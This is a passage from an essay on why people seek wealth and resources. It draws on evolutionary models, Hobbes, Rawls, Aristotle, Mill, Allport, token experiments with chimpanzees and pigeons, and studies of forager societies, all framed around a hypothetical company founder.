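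The simulations leave out mutation and inheritance. Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on their list, including many that evolution might never have reached. They also decided what the list could contain. The creature could come to value water because thirst was one of the two things they let the reward depend on.

### Options in a game, and wealth in place of children

People seem to seek options even when they don't need them. Brändle and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed the choices of 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players begin with four elements, such as water and fire, and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Players tried to make successful combinations, but they also favoured objects that would let them make many more. This preference disappeared in a version without recognizable objects,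 where players could not use what they knew about the world.

The finding is consistent with an inborn liking for options but doesn't establish one. The players needed ordinary knowledge to tell which objects would be useful, and someone without such a liking might choose the same objects because she had worked out that they would help her finish the game.

Parents can leave wealth to their children, unlike objects in a game. In *For Love or Money* (1995), Alan Rogers modelled when selection would favour striving for heritable wealth over having more children. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a couple can divide their farm among six children, who could each raise one child, or among three, who could each raise three. They would have six grandchildren in the first case and nine in the second. A preference for land over more children would spread in these conditions, although it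 would look like a mistake to anyone who counted only the couple's children.

If the children could not inherit, and each raised two children whatever the parents owned, the larger family would have twelve grandchildren and the smaller one six. So the smaller family can end up with more descendants only if its wealth passes to the heirs and lets them raise enough additional children. The heirs must also eventually use the wealth that way. A family that put off having children in every generation to grow richer would die out. In modern times, incomes have risen while fertility has fallen.

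### From what could evolve to what did

Selection might have produced the same behavior in other ways. Rayo and Robson show that inborn knowledge of the relevant facts would work as well as inborn desires, and so would a complete set of instructions for every circumstance. They consider both unrealistic for humans, but allow that it may be an accident of ancestry that we have desires instead. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios neglect useful ideas from other evolutionary work, and that human behavior looks somewhat different once we take those ideas seriously. For example, a forager who followed the simple rule of picking up any food she passed would build up a store without wanting one.

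Money is a particularly difficult case. Rayo and Robson treat it as only a means from the individual's point of view. They note that the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham listed wealth among the simple pleasures but defended this by pointing to what money can buy. People understand very well what money buys, so on Samuelson and Swinkels's argument an inborn liking for money would have little error to correct, even if money were old enough for selection to have produced one. The founder's inborn liking, if she has one, must be for something older that money resembles or provides, such as full stores, control over land, or doing better than last year. What she pursues would depend on which of these she likes. A taste for full stores might draw her to warehouses and leave her indifferent to patents, whereas a taste for doing better than last year could lead her to pursue any figure that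 rises.

She might also have inherited a readiness to learn a desire, rather than the desire itself. Rayo and Robson describe experiments on monkeys that have no inborn fear of snakes but easily acquire one after watching another monkey react with fear. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way. People might similarly learn to value stores or land more easily than other things when they see the people around them value them.

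An inborn liking should persist even when a person knows it serves no purpose, just as people often still fear a snake after learning that it is harmless. If the founder were certain that she and her family would never need more land, and still felt uneasy about selling any, that would be some evidence that the liking is inborn. But she could also have learned this unease from twenty years of profiting from land. Researchers would learn more from young children, or from adults who had never owned anything that paid them a return.

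## Resources as means to almost any end

The founder may have no inborn liking for land, money or computing power, and may want them only because she has noticed how much she can do with them. This explanation assumes little about what evolution gave her, only that she wants something and can reason about how to get it. It also applies to people with different goals, since a missionary, a mathematician and a founder could all have good reasons to raise money.

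A kiln is useful to a potter, but money can buy a kiln, a boat, or a year of free time to work on a proof. Money is a general-purpose means, a resource that serves many different final goals. Someone who doesn't know what she will want next year has more reason to keep money than a kiln. But money has this advantage only where other people will accept it, and even there it can't buy everything she might want, such as an old friend's trust.

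### Hobbes on keeping what one has

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used "power" to mean whatever a person has now that will help him get what he wants later, including riches and friends as well as armies. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) attributed to all people "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die.

Hobbes argued that even someone who is content with moderate power, and expects no greater pleasure than he already has, would seek more power because he could not otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. People want to enjoy things in the future as well as now, so they try to secure the means to do so.

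Suppose two neighbouring kings have 1,000 soldiers each, and neither wants the other's land. The first recruits 200 more in case the second attacks. The second doesn't know why the first is recruiting, so he recruits 300 more. The first king now faces a larger army than his own and has to recruit again. Both armies keep growing, although each king would have been happy with 1,000 soldiers. This resembles the contest for rank among the five founders, except that the kings would stop if they could trust each other.

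Hobbes wrote that kings secure their power at home by laws and abroad by wars, and then want something else. Some want fame from new conquests, some want ease and pleasure, and others want admiration for their skill in some art. He thought nobody could live without desires, any more than without senses. But new desires need not make a king more powerful, since a king who turned to pleasure might spend more than he gathered.

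The argument from security depends on how much danger people are in. Hobbes also observed that people who want ease or knowledge tend to obey a ruler who protects everyone, and to rely less on protecting themselves. The founder lives in a country with courts and banks and can spread her $50 million across many investments, so she hardly needs a second company to keep it safe. The argument fits her first company better, because a rival with more capital might have driven it out of business.

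### Goods that everyone is supposed to want

The American philosopher John Rawls made a similar argument that does not involve danger. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) defines primary goods as things that a rational person wants whatever else she wants. His main examples are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and he adds a sense of one's own worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Original Position* describes income and wealth in his theory as "all-purpose means".

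Rawls needed primary goods for a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it or their own plans. He argues that someone can still choose well because she knows that she will have some plan and that more liberty, opportunity and wealth will generally help with it. She may later find that she doesn't want so much, for religious or other reasons, but then nobody will force her to accept it.

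The people in the thought experiment try to do as well as possible by their own standards and do not care whether others do better. So they would want wealth even if nobody else knew they had it, unlike people who want it for status.

People who don't know their plans of life might still be satisfied with a moderate amount of primary goods. Rawls thinks they would choose cautiously, partly because they may care very little about anything above a satisfactory minimum. *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a critique of his theory, takes this to mean that a plan of life requires a certain sufficiency of primary goods, so these goods serve needs rather than desires. But then it is not obvious why anyone should always prefer more. One possible answer is that people who don't know their plans can't know how much is enough, so more wealth gives them a better chance of having enough.

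In 1973 two philosophers objected that primary goods favour some plans of life over others, and Piper summarizes both objections in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Adina Schwartz argued in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* that people who assume more is better will help to create a society based on a preference for more wealth, which someone who then discovered she was a socialist would find unacceptable. Thomas Nagel argued that the very idea of primary goods favours individualistic plans over those that depend on people's relations with one another.

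Suppose a woman wants above all to live in a village where nobody owns much and everyone farms together. As Rawls points out, she can refuse extra wealth for herself. But her neighbours can still make such a village impossible by accepting theirs and buying tractors.

Rawls later changed his account. In a preface he wrote in 1990, he called it a serious weakness that the first edition left unclear whether primary goods depend only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He decided that they depend on the ideal. In the revised account, they are what people need as free and equal citizens, who have a sense of justice and can form and revise their own idea of a good life. He contrasted these needs with preferences and desires. Rawls does not mention Schwartz or Nagel in this passage, but his revision partly answers them, because a socialist may need an income as a citizen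 even if she has no wish to be richer.

This reply does more to defend his theory of justice than to explain behavior, because what citizens need may differ from what they try to get. The psychological claim cannot rely on it and probably has to be weaker. Money helps with most plans, makes little difference to some, and gets in the way of a few.

### Ten projects

Suppose a person will take up one of ten equally likely projects but doesn't yet know which. The projects cost 1, 2, and so on up to 10 units of money. She can gather money now, but she will have no use for it except to fund the project.

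| Units she holds | Projects she could afford | Chance that she can afford hers | Added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cheapest | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | The two cheapest | 20% | 10 points |
| 5 | The five cheapest | 50% | 10 points |
| 10 | All ten | 100% | 10 points |
| 11 | All ten | 100% | Nothing |

A person has a reason to gather money before she knows what it is for. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro make a similar argument about machines. If gathering money took little effort, ten people in her position would all want ten units of it, although one might go on to build a chapel and another to breed orchids, and none would have a reason to want an eleventh.

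If each of the ten instead knows from the start that she has a different project, all ten want the first unit, nine want the second, and only one wants the tenth. So people with different goals all have a use for some money, but fewer have a use for a lot of it. To explain a large fortune by its usefulness, we have to assume that its owner has very expensive goals or is very uncertain about what she will need.

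Gathering also takes effort. Suppose that completing her project is worth 100 to the woman who doesn't know which one it will be. Each of the first ten units is then worth 10, since it adds ten percentage points to her chance. If each unit takes effort equal to 6 on the same scale, she should gather all ten. If the effort is 2 for the first unit, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and so on, it reaches 10 at the fifth, and she should stop there with an even chance of having enough for her project. Economists' general rule is to gather until the value of one more unit equals the effort it takes.

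The risk of losing resources can raise the limit. If there is a one in five chance that a thief will take one unit before she starts, ten units give her only a 98 per cent chance of affording her project. An eleventh makes it certain, so that unit is worth 2 to her, but a twelfth is still worth nothing. She might want the eleventh for the same reason that Hobbes's moderate man wants more power, though not if it costs her 6.

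### Saving, heirs and expensive plans

Economists use the term precautionary saving for what people save because their future is uncertain. Suppose a carpenter earns 100 this year and will earn either 50 or 150 next year, with equal probability. Her average income will stay the same, so she may seem to have no reason to save. But money is worth more to her when she has less to spend. If we assume that an extra unit is worth 1/x to her when she spends x, it will be worth 1/50 in a bad year and 1/150 in a good one, or 1/75 on average. This year it is worth only 1/100. She should therefore save an amount s that makes the value of a unit the same in both years:

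1/(100 − s) = ½ × 1/(50 + s) + ½ × 1/(150 + s)

Leaving interest aside, she should save about 11. If she were certain to earn 100 next year, she should save nothing.

She saves more because of the risk because a drop in her spending raises the value of a unit by more than an equal rise lowers it. When her spending falls from 100 to 50, the value of a unit rises by 1/100, but when her spending rises from 100 to 150, the value falls by only 1/300. If the two changes were equal, she might still dislike the risk and pay to avoid it, but she would have no reason to save more.

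This precautionary motive also weakens as people get richer. If the carpenter had 10,000 units in the bank and the same uncertainty about her income, that uncertainty would lead her to save only about a quarter of a unit more. Rich people may face larger risks, especially if most of their money is in one company. But the founder has sold her company, so precaution alone can't explain why she wants much more than $50 million.

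Bequests can absorb more. If the founder divides her money equally among twelve grandchildren, each gets a little over $4 million, and she may want them to have more. Large projects can absorb more still. Governments and charities already spend billions of dollars a year on malaria, so $50 million would be far too little for a woman whose final goal is to end the disease.

Such goals can still have a limit. Rawls argues that justice requires each generation to save for later ones only until society can support just institutions. After that, each generation must preserve what it has but need not add to it. People might save more for other purposes, but Rawls thinks that they want meaningful work in free association with others, and that great wealth is unnecessary for this and likely to become a hindrance.

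People's plans can also grow with their means. Rawls assumes that people can adjust their idea of a good life to their situation, which in his theory lets them accept a fair share without complaint. But the same ability could make a rich person more ambitious. With $50 million, the founder can seriously consider projects she would once have dismissed as daydreams. If she thinks of a more expensive project every time her wealth grows, she may never have enough. An observer would then struggle to tell whether she wants money for her projects or thinks of projects because she wants to keep making money.

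She may also be able to earn more now than when she was poorer. Suppose, as with the carpenter, that the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to what she has, and that a year's work adds 10 per cent to her fortune. Going from $50 million to $55 million is then worth as much to her as going from $1 million to $1.1 million was. If she values a year of leisure as much as before, she has just as much reason to work. But leisure may be worth more to her now that she can afford to travel, and her opportunities may not have grown as fast as her fortune.

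### Planning for things no ancestor had

All of this assumes that people can recognize the usefulness of things their ancestors never saw. Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a particular kind of problem, from improvisational intelligence, which works out solutions to new ones. A forager might notice that a particular fallen branch will let her reach a beehive before the rain comes. That fact is useful only for an afternoon, so selection could not have built it into her, but she can use it if she can reason about branches and bees. Cosmides and Tooby expect improvisational intelligence to depend on many specialized mechanisms working together.

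Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), asks why natural selection gave foragers minds that could also do science and mathematics. He argues that human ancestors made their living by reasoning about causes, cooperating, and sharing what they learned. People can invent a trap, or a way to cook a poisonous root, within one lifetime, while the animal or plant needs many generations to evolve a new defence. Pinker thinks people extend these abilities to abstract subjects by analogy and by combining ideas they already have. The founder, for example, might understand a patent as a fence around an invention.

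Neither account requires people to have new final goals. The psychologist Keith Stanovich goes further in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), where he compares people to robots on Mars. Signals from Earth take too long to arrive for engineers to steer a robot around every rock, so they have to give it general goals and let it plan for itself. Similarly, genes can't specify what a person should do in every situation, and selection has left people able to plan. People can use this ability to pursue their own goals even when they have fewer descendants as a result. For example, contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children, although the enjoyment evolved because it led to children.

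A person's reasoning has to start from something she already wants, and the comparison with robots doesn't explain where those wants come from. Stanovich warns that ideas can spread through a society without benefiting the people who hold them, much as genes can spread without making anyone happier. The founder might plan brilliantly to make a fortune that she wants only because everyone around her assumes she should. Stanovich therefore recommends that people examine their desires and ask which ones they want to have.

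### The founder's plan

Suppose the founder wants to develop a medical scanner cheap enough for village clinics. She expects this to cost $400 million, and she has $50 million. She can raise more by issuing shares, and patents may persuade investors that no rival will copy the scanner. Rented computing power lets her test designs before she builds them. Each resource has a use in her plan, and if she found a way to design the scanner without the computing power, she would stop renting it.

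Her plan also explains why she is willing to risk much of her savings. If she wanted money mainly as a precaution, or simply liked having a lot of it, she would probably leave it in the bank. Someone who wants money for a project has a reason to spend it when the project requires it.

The order of events could help test this explanation. If she was already thinking about the scanner when she sold her first company, the scanner may be why she wanted more money. But if she decided to start another company and then spent six months looking for an idea, the scanner can't be why she went back to work. She might still have wanted some project or other, as in the example of the ten projects, or missed running a company.

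### Wealth that nobody uses

The usefulness of money is a weaker explanation for fortunes that nobody uses. Suppose a man lives on $60,000 a year, keeps adding to his $50 million, and dies without a will or any plan for the money. He could have lived as he did for more than 800 years without earning any more.

He might have had a good reason to hold some money that he never spent. Someone who insures a house for forty years has not wasted the money because the house never burned down. People also don't know how long they will live. If a woman of 85 spends $60,000 a year and thinks she might reach 105, she needs $1.2 million, leaving interest aside. She may have planned sensibly even if she dies next week with all of it unspent. But such precautions explain only a small part of the man's $50 million.

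A hoard also probably gives its owner little power. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that riches bring power to a generous owner by winning him friends and servants, but otherwise only expose him to envy. He added in chapter 11 that frugality, though a virtue in the poor, makes a man unfit for anything that takes many people's strength, because people need rewards to keep up their efforts. The man could have hired hundreds of people with his $50 million, but it did little for him while he refused to spend it.

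Someone who believes that people want money only for its uses could explain any fortune, however large, by supposing that its owner had a vast project in mind or feared a disaster. To make this explanation convincing in the man's case, we would need evidence of the project or the fear apart from the money itself, such as letters to architects or a large stockpile of food.

An annuity, which pays an income for life in return for a lump sum, would provide another test. If he saved only because he feared outliving his money, he should be glad to buy one at a fair price, provided that it protected him against inflation and he trusted the insurer to pay. He should then feel free to spend the income. If he bought the annuity but kept saving most of the income, and could not say what for, the usefulness of the savings would not explain why he wanted them.

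## How means come to be wanted for their own sake

The man who buys an annuity and goes on saving may have grown up poor and learned to put money aside for the rent. Forty years later he can easily pay the rent, but he still enjoys watching his balance rise and hates to see it fall. Money has become an acquired end for him, something he first wanted as a means and now wants for its own sake. People can come to want even recent inventions this way, such as share certificates, for which they have no inborn liking.

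### Aristotle on wealth with a limit and without one

In *Politics*, Aristotle distinguishes two ways of getting wealth. In the first, the head of a household gathers the food, tools and other goods it needs to live well. Aristotle regards these goods as instruments and thinks no craft needs unlimited instruments. A carpenter with enough saws, for example, has no use for another.

The second way grew out of trade. People can wear a shoe or exchange it, and at first they exchanged things only to get what they lacked. Once they had coins, some of them learned to buy and sell for profit. Aristotle thinks this is why people often suppose that wealth is just a quantity of money. Wealth of this kind has no limit, because every craft pursues its end as far as it can but uses its means only as far as the end requires. A doctor tries to make her patient as healthy as possible, but she prescribes only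 as much medicine as that requires. Someone whose end is money likewise tries to get as much of it as possible.

The end that a means serves limits how much of the means people want. That limit can disappear when they come to want the means for its own sake, but it doesn't have to. Someone can enjoy an evening walk for its own sake and still not want to walk all night. Aristotle's argument shows that a person who wants money for itself has lost one reason to stop acquiring it, but she may have others.

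He also explains how people come to pursue money without limit. Both ways of getting wealth involve money, so Aristotle thinks people easily mistake one for the other and conclude that a household's business is to make its money grow. Others care only about staying alive, and they want unlimited means because they want unlimited life. Still others think a good life consists of bodily pleasures, which are expensive. Aristotle complains that such people use every ability to make money, even courage and medicine, which have other purposes. But people who want money for survival or pleasure still want it as a means, so only those who confuse the two ways of getting wealth have clearly come to want it for its own sake.

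### Mill's pebbles and Simmel's chain of purposes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill writes in *Utilitarianism* that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since it is worth only what it will buy. But he thought people associate it so often with the things it buys that they come to want it intensely for itself. They may want to possess it more than to spend it, and this desire can grow even as they lose interest in what they could buy. Mill thought people come to love power, fame and virtue in the same way.

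Mill also held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he explained the desire for money as an end by saying that money becomes part of the person's happiness. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore calls this a plain contradiction, because Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are neither. A defender of Mill could say that the miser really wants the pleasure of having money, but then money is a means again. If the miser refused a pill that would give him the same pleasure while thieves emptied his chest, he would want the money and not just the pleasure. Moore's objection weakens Mill's theory of happiness but doesn't show that Mill was wrong to observe that misers want money for its own sake.

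In *Philosophy of Money*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel treats money as the most extreme case of a general tendency for means to become ends. He argues that when a goal takes many steps, people do better if they concentrate on the next step than if they keep the final purpose in mind. A founder working to provide for her grandchildren, for example, reads a lease more carefully if she isn't thinking about them. If the work takes twenty years, she may stop thinking about its purpose at all.

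Money is especially likely to replace the purposes it serves because it has no particular use of its own. *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money*, a summary of Simmel's argument, says that all the things money could do always add up to more than any one thing it does. With $100 a man could buy shoes, a good dinner or a train ticket. If he buys the shoes, he gives up the dinner and the journey, so even a fair purchase can feel like a loss, even though he could never have had all three for $100. Keeping the money is worth about as much as the best of the three, plus whatever he gains by deciding later. A person who values his savings by everything they might buy, added together, will overvalue them and find it hard to spend them.

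### Allport's motives that outlive their causes

Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it. In his examples, a man who went to sea to earn a living becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A musician who first practised because someone mocked her playing now loves her instrument more than anything. A miser who learned thrift when he was poor grows more miserly after he is financially secure. Allport's closest parallel to the founder is a businessman who has long been secure but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans.

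Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts or early drives. William McDougall thought that a collector of ornaments, an elderly philanthropist and a mother all drew their energy from the parental instinct. Allport replied that the theorists' lists of basic motives differed widely, and that no such list could account for the variety of things people want. He compared a motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it. If he was right, removing the original need should leave the later motive as strong as before.

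Allport supported this with experiments on animals. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when they were full. Others kept taking a long path to food for a time after learning a short one. In another experiment, a researcher twice put a sticky solution on rats' ears. A month later the irritation had gone, but the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often. Allport also mentioned factory workers who sped up for a bonus and kept up the pace after it ended.

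These findings show that behavior can outlast its cause, but not that anyone wants to continue it. A man who has moved house may drive to his old address by mistake without wanting to live there. The effects may also fade, and Allport admits that the experiment on ears didn't show whether the habit was permanent. The businessman is a more convincing example because he overcomes obstacles and makes sacrifices. But Allport presents him as a familiar type and gives no data, and such a man might still be working for other people's respect.

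McDougall also objected that if practice turned means into ends, people should have a passion for getting dressed, which they do every day. Allport answered that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. Young children like to dress themselves, but dressing soon becomes automatic, whereas nobody finishes learning a craft or a science. Similarly, adults who are interrupted in a task remember it better than a finished one and try to return to it. On this view, a fortune could hold someone's interest for life because no sum completes it. But an investor whose money grew without effort might find it as dull as getting dressed.

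Another criticism is that "functional autonomy" only names what needs explaining. Saying that the banker's motive has become autonomous doesn't do much to explain why he misses the sea. Allport's point about incomplete tasks explains more, but we still can't use it to predict who will be affected. After thirty years of work that is never finished, one accountant may be miserable in retirement while another never thinks of accounts again. Allport could fairly reply that the physiology behind his rivals' concepts, drives and conditioning, was just as poorly understood, but that leaves all of them without an explanation.

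### Learning to work for a token

Conditioned reinforcement is a more specific mechanism. A reinforcer is anything that makes an animal more likely to repeat the behavior that produced it. Food is a reinforcer without any training, but a sound or a light can become one if it regularly comes with food. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes an early demonstration by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which a click that had accompanied food kept an animal pressing a lever when no food came.

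Psychologists call a reinforcer "generalized" if it is linked to several rewards, as money is. Skinner expected these to be stronger and more lasting, because at any time the animal is likely to lack at least one of the rewards. Suppose each of a person's wants is satisfied 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A token that buys only food is then useless to her 80 per cent of the time. If it buys ten different things, it is useless only when all ten wants are satisfied at once, which happens about 11 per cent of the time. If it buys twenty, that falls to about 1 per cent. So she almost always has a use for tokens that buy many things, even when she has enough food, drink or company.

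The argument is plausible, but *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) reports surprisingly little evidence for it from earlier experiments, which had produced only weak and temporary effects. In the 2014 experiment, pigeons pecked a key to light small lamps, which served as tokens. Some tokens could be exchanged for food, some for water, and some for either. When the birds were short of water, they earned more of the tokens that could be exchanged for either than of the food-only or water-only tokens. They also saved up more tokens before exchanging them when starting an exchange took more pecks.

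Tan and Hackenberg (2015) thought that research on generalized reinforcers had still barely begun. In their experiment, pigeons' demand was strongest for tokens that bought only food and second strongest for tokens that bought either food or water. So a token that buys more kinds of reward isn't always more attractive.

*Using Progressive Ratio Schedules to Evaluate Edible, Leisure, and Token Reinforcement* (Russell, 2013) reports a more direct test of satiation in three children with autism or developmental delays. Each reward required more work than the last, and the test measured when the child stopped. Two of the three worked longest for tokens. When two of the children could eat snacks beforehand, they gave up sooner when working for snacks but not when working for tokens. This is what Skinner's argument predicts, although the sample is very small.

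None of this shows that the children had come to want the tokens for their own sake. A child who is full of snacks can still exchange a token for a toy, so she has a reason to keep working for tokens as a means. To find out whether she wants them for themselves, we would need to see whether she keeps working for them when she can't exchange them for anything.

### Chimpanzees with poker chips

John Wolfe and J. T. Cowles ran the best-known token experiments in the 1930s, with young chimpanzees. *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of Wolfe's work in *Natural History*, describes how six of the chimpanzees learned to put white poker chips in a vending machine that gave a grape for each. They then lifted a weighted handle as readily for chips as for grapes. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe and Cowles as evidence that chimpanzees respond similarly to tokens and to food.

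The animals differed in how well they could wait. Velt worked hard if he could spend each chip at once, but stopped if he had to hold his chips for an hour. Moos and Bimba would work for chips they couldn't spend until the next day. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, consider this kind of delay important. An animal that exchanges tokens immediately may be acting on a simple association, whereas one that collects and keeps them is treating them a little more like money.

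Moos worked much less for chips when he already had some. He had to lift an 18-pound handle for each chip, and he once collected 185 in ten minutes. When he started with none, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips first, he lifted it 13 times and stopped with 43. If he had wanted chips without limit, the first 30 should have made no difference. If he had been saving up to a fixed number, say 100, he should have lifted the handle 70 times. This suggests that having some chips made him less eager for more, just as eating a few grapes might make him less eager for more grapes.

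The chimpanzees also cared about what the chips would buy. At first they grabbed brass slugs as eagerly as white chips, but the slugs bought nothing, and within days they ignored the slugs and refused to work for them. In another of Wolfe's experiments, which DeFulio and colleagues describe, yellow chips bought water and black ones bought peanuts. Three chimpanzees generally chose yellow chips when they had gone without water and black ones when they had gone without food.

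These results fit the idea that the chimpanzees wanted chips as a means of getting grapes. But the slugs had never bought anything, so the chimpanzees had no earlier reason to become attached to them. A better test would take white chips that had bought grapes for years, make them worthless, and see how long the chimpanzees kept collecting them. This would still only test attachment to the chips themselves, and people may instead become attached to buying power. When a government withdraws a banknote, savers hurry to exchange it because they want money that can buy things, but they may want that buying power for its own sake and never intend to use it.

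Trader, a capuchin monkey described in the same article, came closer to acting for the sake of the activity. He could exchange chips of several colors for different foods. Sometimes, usually after eating a lot of his favorite food, he handed over green chips, which bought bread he wouldn't eat, or yellow ones, which bought nothing. The magazine suggests that he liked making deals. Some researchers have similarly attributed exchanges of useless objects by ravens and capuchins to a liking for exchange. But *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* offers a simpler explanation. It reports that the crows and magpies sometimes pushed other objects through the mesh when they had no tokens, and they may have learned that handing something over brings food. Trader could have learned the same thing, although his full stomach makes this less obvious.

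Some writers took the poker chips as evidence that chimpanzees can think in symbols. In *Cumulative Record*, Skinner reports that he trained a rat to behave similarly, to show that conditioning was enough. If he was right, a person could come to want money without reasoning or noticing. But a love of ever larger sums also requires some arithmetic, which other primates find difficult. Beran and Parrish describe an experiment in which capuchins chose between one token worth three pieces of food and up to five tokens worth one piece each. Only four of the ten monkeys consistently got the most food they could. No chimpanzee in the poker-chip experiments could have understood what a man enjoys when he watches his balance grow from $50 million to $51 million.

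### Whether such a want is a mistake

Aristotle thinks that people who want money without limit misunderstand it. Coins depend on custom and become worthless if people stop accepting them, and Midas, in the legend, could starve while surrounded by gold. Money is good only because it helps people live well, so someone who gives up living well to get more of it sacrifices the end for the means.

Mill sees nothing wrong in wanting a former means for its own sake. He thinks life would offer very little happiness if people could enjoy only what they enjoyed from the start, and that acquired pleasures can last longer than bodily ones and fill more of a person's life. But he accepts the love of money only up to the point where it does more harm than good to the general happiness. He sets no such limit on the love of virtue, because it makes people useful to one another.

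Aristotle and Mill could probably agree that Allport's musician, who began to play because someone mocked her, need not stop now that the mockery has ended. So a desire is not mistaken just because it began as a desire for a means. Aristotle's objection to wanting money for its own sake has to be that a pile of money, unlike music, can't be part of a good life. Someone who shares Mill's view could answer that this depends on the person, and that a man who enjoys his savings and harms nobody has lost nothing.

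But the man can be mistaken by his own standards. If he saves because he believes the next million will make him feel safe, and no earlier million has, he has good evidence that his belief is false. If he ruins his health for his business but cares more about his health, he is giving up what he wants more. Allport doubts that seeing this would be enough to stop him. He points out that phobias often persist after a patient discovers how they began, and he thinks acquired motives can too.

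### The founder after twenty years of earning

If the founder has come to want a means for its own sake, we should expect her to keep pursuing it after its original purpose is gone. Suppose she first raised money to develop a cheap medical scanner, and another inventor then gives away a design for one. If she now wants money for its own sake, she will keep raising it and may soon find another project to justify doing so.

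She may instead have come to love the work, as the sailor loved the sea. If she would rather run a company that will never make her richer than double her fortune on condition that she never work again, money is not her acquired end. Allport's view also fits her return after eighteen months. Selling the first company finished one task, but she was still learning to be a founder, and Allport reports that the urge to resume an interrupted task grows stronger during an idle interval.

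The view also predicts that the founder's past matters more than her present wealth. Suppose her sister, who has a similar temperament, won $50 million in a lottery at 25 and never had to earn anything. The sister has spent money as often as anyone, so she may have learned to like having it, but she has had no chance to become attached to making it. If the sister is just as eager to build companies, the founder's eagerness probably doesn't come from her twenty years of work. If the sister is less eager, the evidence is less clear, because those years also gave the founder skills and contacts that make a second company much easier to start. A more informative test would be to ask both women to give up a million dollars that neither will ever need, and see who minds more.

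## Societies and markets that reward accumulation

Both sisters grew up in a country where a woman can own a million dollars, keep it in a bank and leave it to her children. Foragers in a camp of thirty people can do none of these things. On one view, people seek wealth without limit only under certain institutions, meaning the rules and customs by which a society organizes work and property. Human nature and the ability to reason about means would not be enough without these institutions. If this is right, the founder started her second company mainly because of her country's institutions.

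### Foragers who keep very little

The anthropologist James Woodburn divided hunting and gathering societies into two kinds in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), which P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* quotes at length. In an immediate-return society, people eat food on the day they get it or over the next few days, and they don't store it. Their tools are light and easy to replace. In a delayed-return society, people hold assets that pay off over months or years, such as boats, fish traps, beehives or stored food. Farmers who work for themselves also fit this category, because crops take months to ripen.

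A farmer depends on other people to help with the work and to respect her claim to the crop, whereas a man among the Hadza of Tanzania or the !Kung of the Kalahari depends on no particular person for his food and can move to another camp after a quarrel. In *Are immediate-return strategies adaptive?*, Layton (2005) objects that "delayed return" combines separate things, such as technology and territory. He argues that each of them, like immediate return, suits particular environments.

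In both these peoples a few men kill most of the large animals, and people know how to dry meat. A good hunter could store it and use it to win followers, but custom prevents him. The !Kung expect him to belittle his own success, and they scorn boasting. The need to travel light only partly explains these nomads' customs, because they also disapprove of people who accumulate beads, arrowheads or arrow poison, which are easy to carry. Hadza men spend much of their time gambling for arrows, knives and pipes, so these things often change owners. Every man also owns weapons that can kill people, so a greedy man has reason to fear his neighbours.

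Anthropologists use the term demand sharing for the custom of giving things up because someone asks for them. Among the Hadza, if someone has two knives, a person with fewer will ask for one. The custom greatly reduces the gain from extra work. Hadza camps average about 30 people, who divide food almost evenly, so a man who brings back an extra 3 kilos of meat eats about 100 grams of it. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, compare this to a tax of nearly 100 per cent.

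People adjust how much they work to whether their society rewards accumulation. Kaplan (2000), in *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”*, cites fieldwork by Polly Wiessner, who found that the !Kung tried not to become a "have". Men who had killed several large animals stopped hunting for a while and let others repay them. Women rarely gathered more than their families needed for a few days.

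### Few wants, or little to gain

Marshall Sahlins argued in *The Original Affluent Society* that people can satisfy their wants either by producing much or by desiring little, and that foragers did so by desiring little. He estimated that they got their food in three to five hours a day and had plenty of leisure. On his account, the idea that human needs are infinite came much later.

Kaplan finds the evidence on working hours weak. Much of it comes from two surveys. One covered Aboriginal groups in northern Australia in 1948. Its most informative group was nine adults with no children to feed, whom the researchers had collected from a mission station and persuaded to live on wild food. On the fifth day several of the men left to buy flour and rice. In the other, the anthropologist Richard Lee followed a !Kung camp for four weeks in 1964 and found that adults spent about 20 hours a week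 getting food. When he later added toolmaking, cooking, fetching water and other chores, the total came to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women. Lee pointed out that people in industrial countries also do chores after work, so the !Kung may still work less. But several researchers who lived with them describe them as thin and often hungry.

Even a very short working week would not show that people want little. Sahlins had almost no direct evidence of what foragers wanted, and largely inferred it from how little they worked. Kaplan suggests that they might instead stop early because more hunting might catch nothing or because neighbours might claim the catch. The G/wi of the central Kalahari rest in the shade from about ten until four to avoid heatstroke.

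Many foragers now want rifles, cars and video recorders. Sahlins could reply that the markets that brought these goods also created the desire for them. *The Original Affluent Society and the Culture of Scarcity* (Xenos, 2021) draws a similar idea from Adam Smith and David Hume, who described how commercial societies keep producing new needs. This explanation works less well for an elderly !Kung man who asked Lee for a blanket. Lee told him he would only give it away. The man answered that he had been giving all his life, and now that he was old he wanted something for himself.

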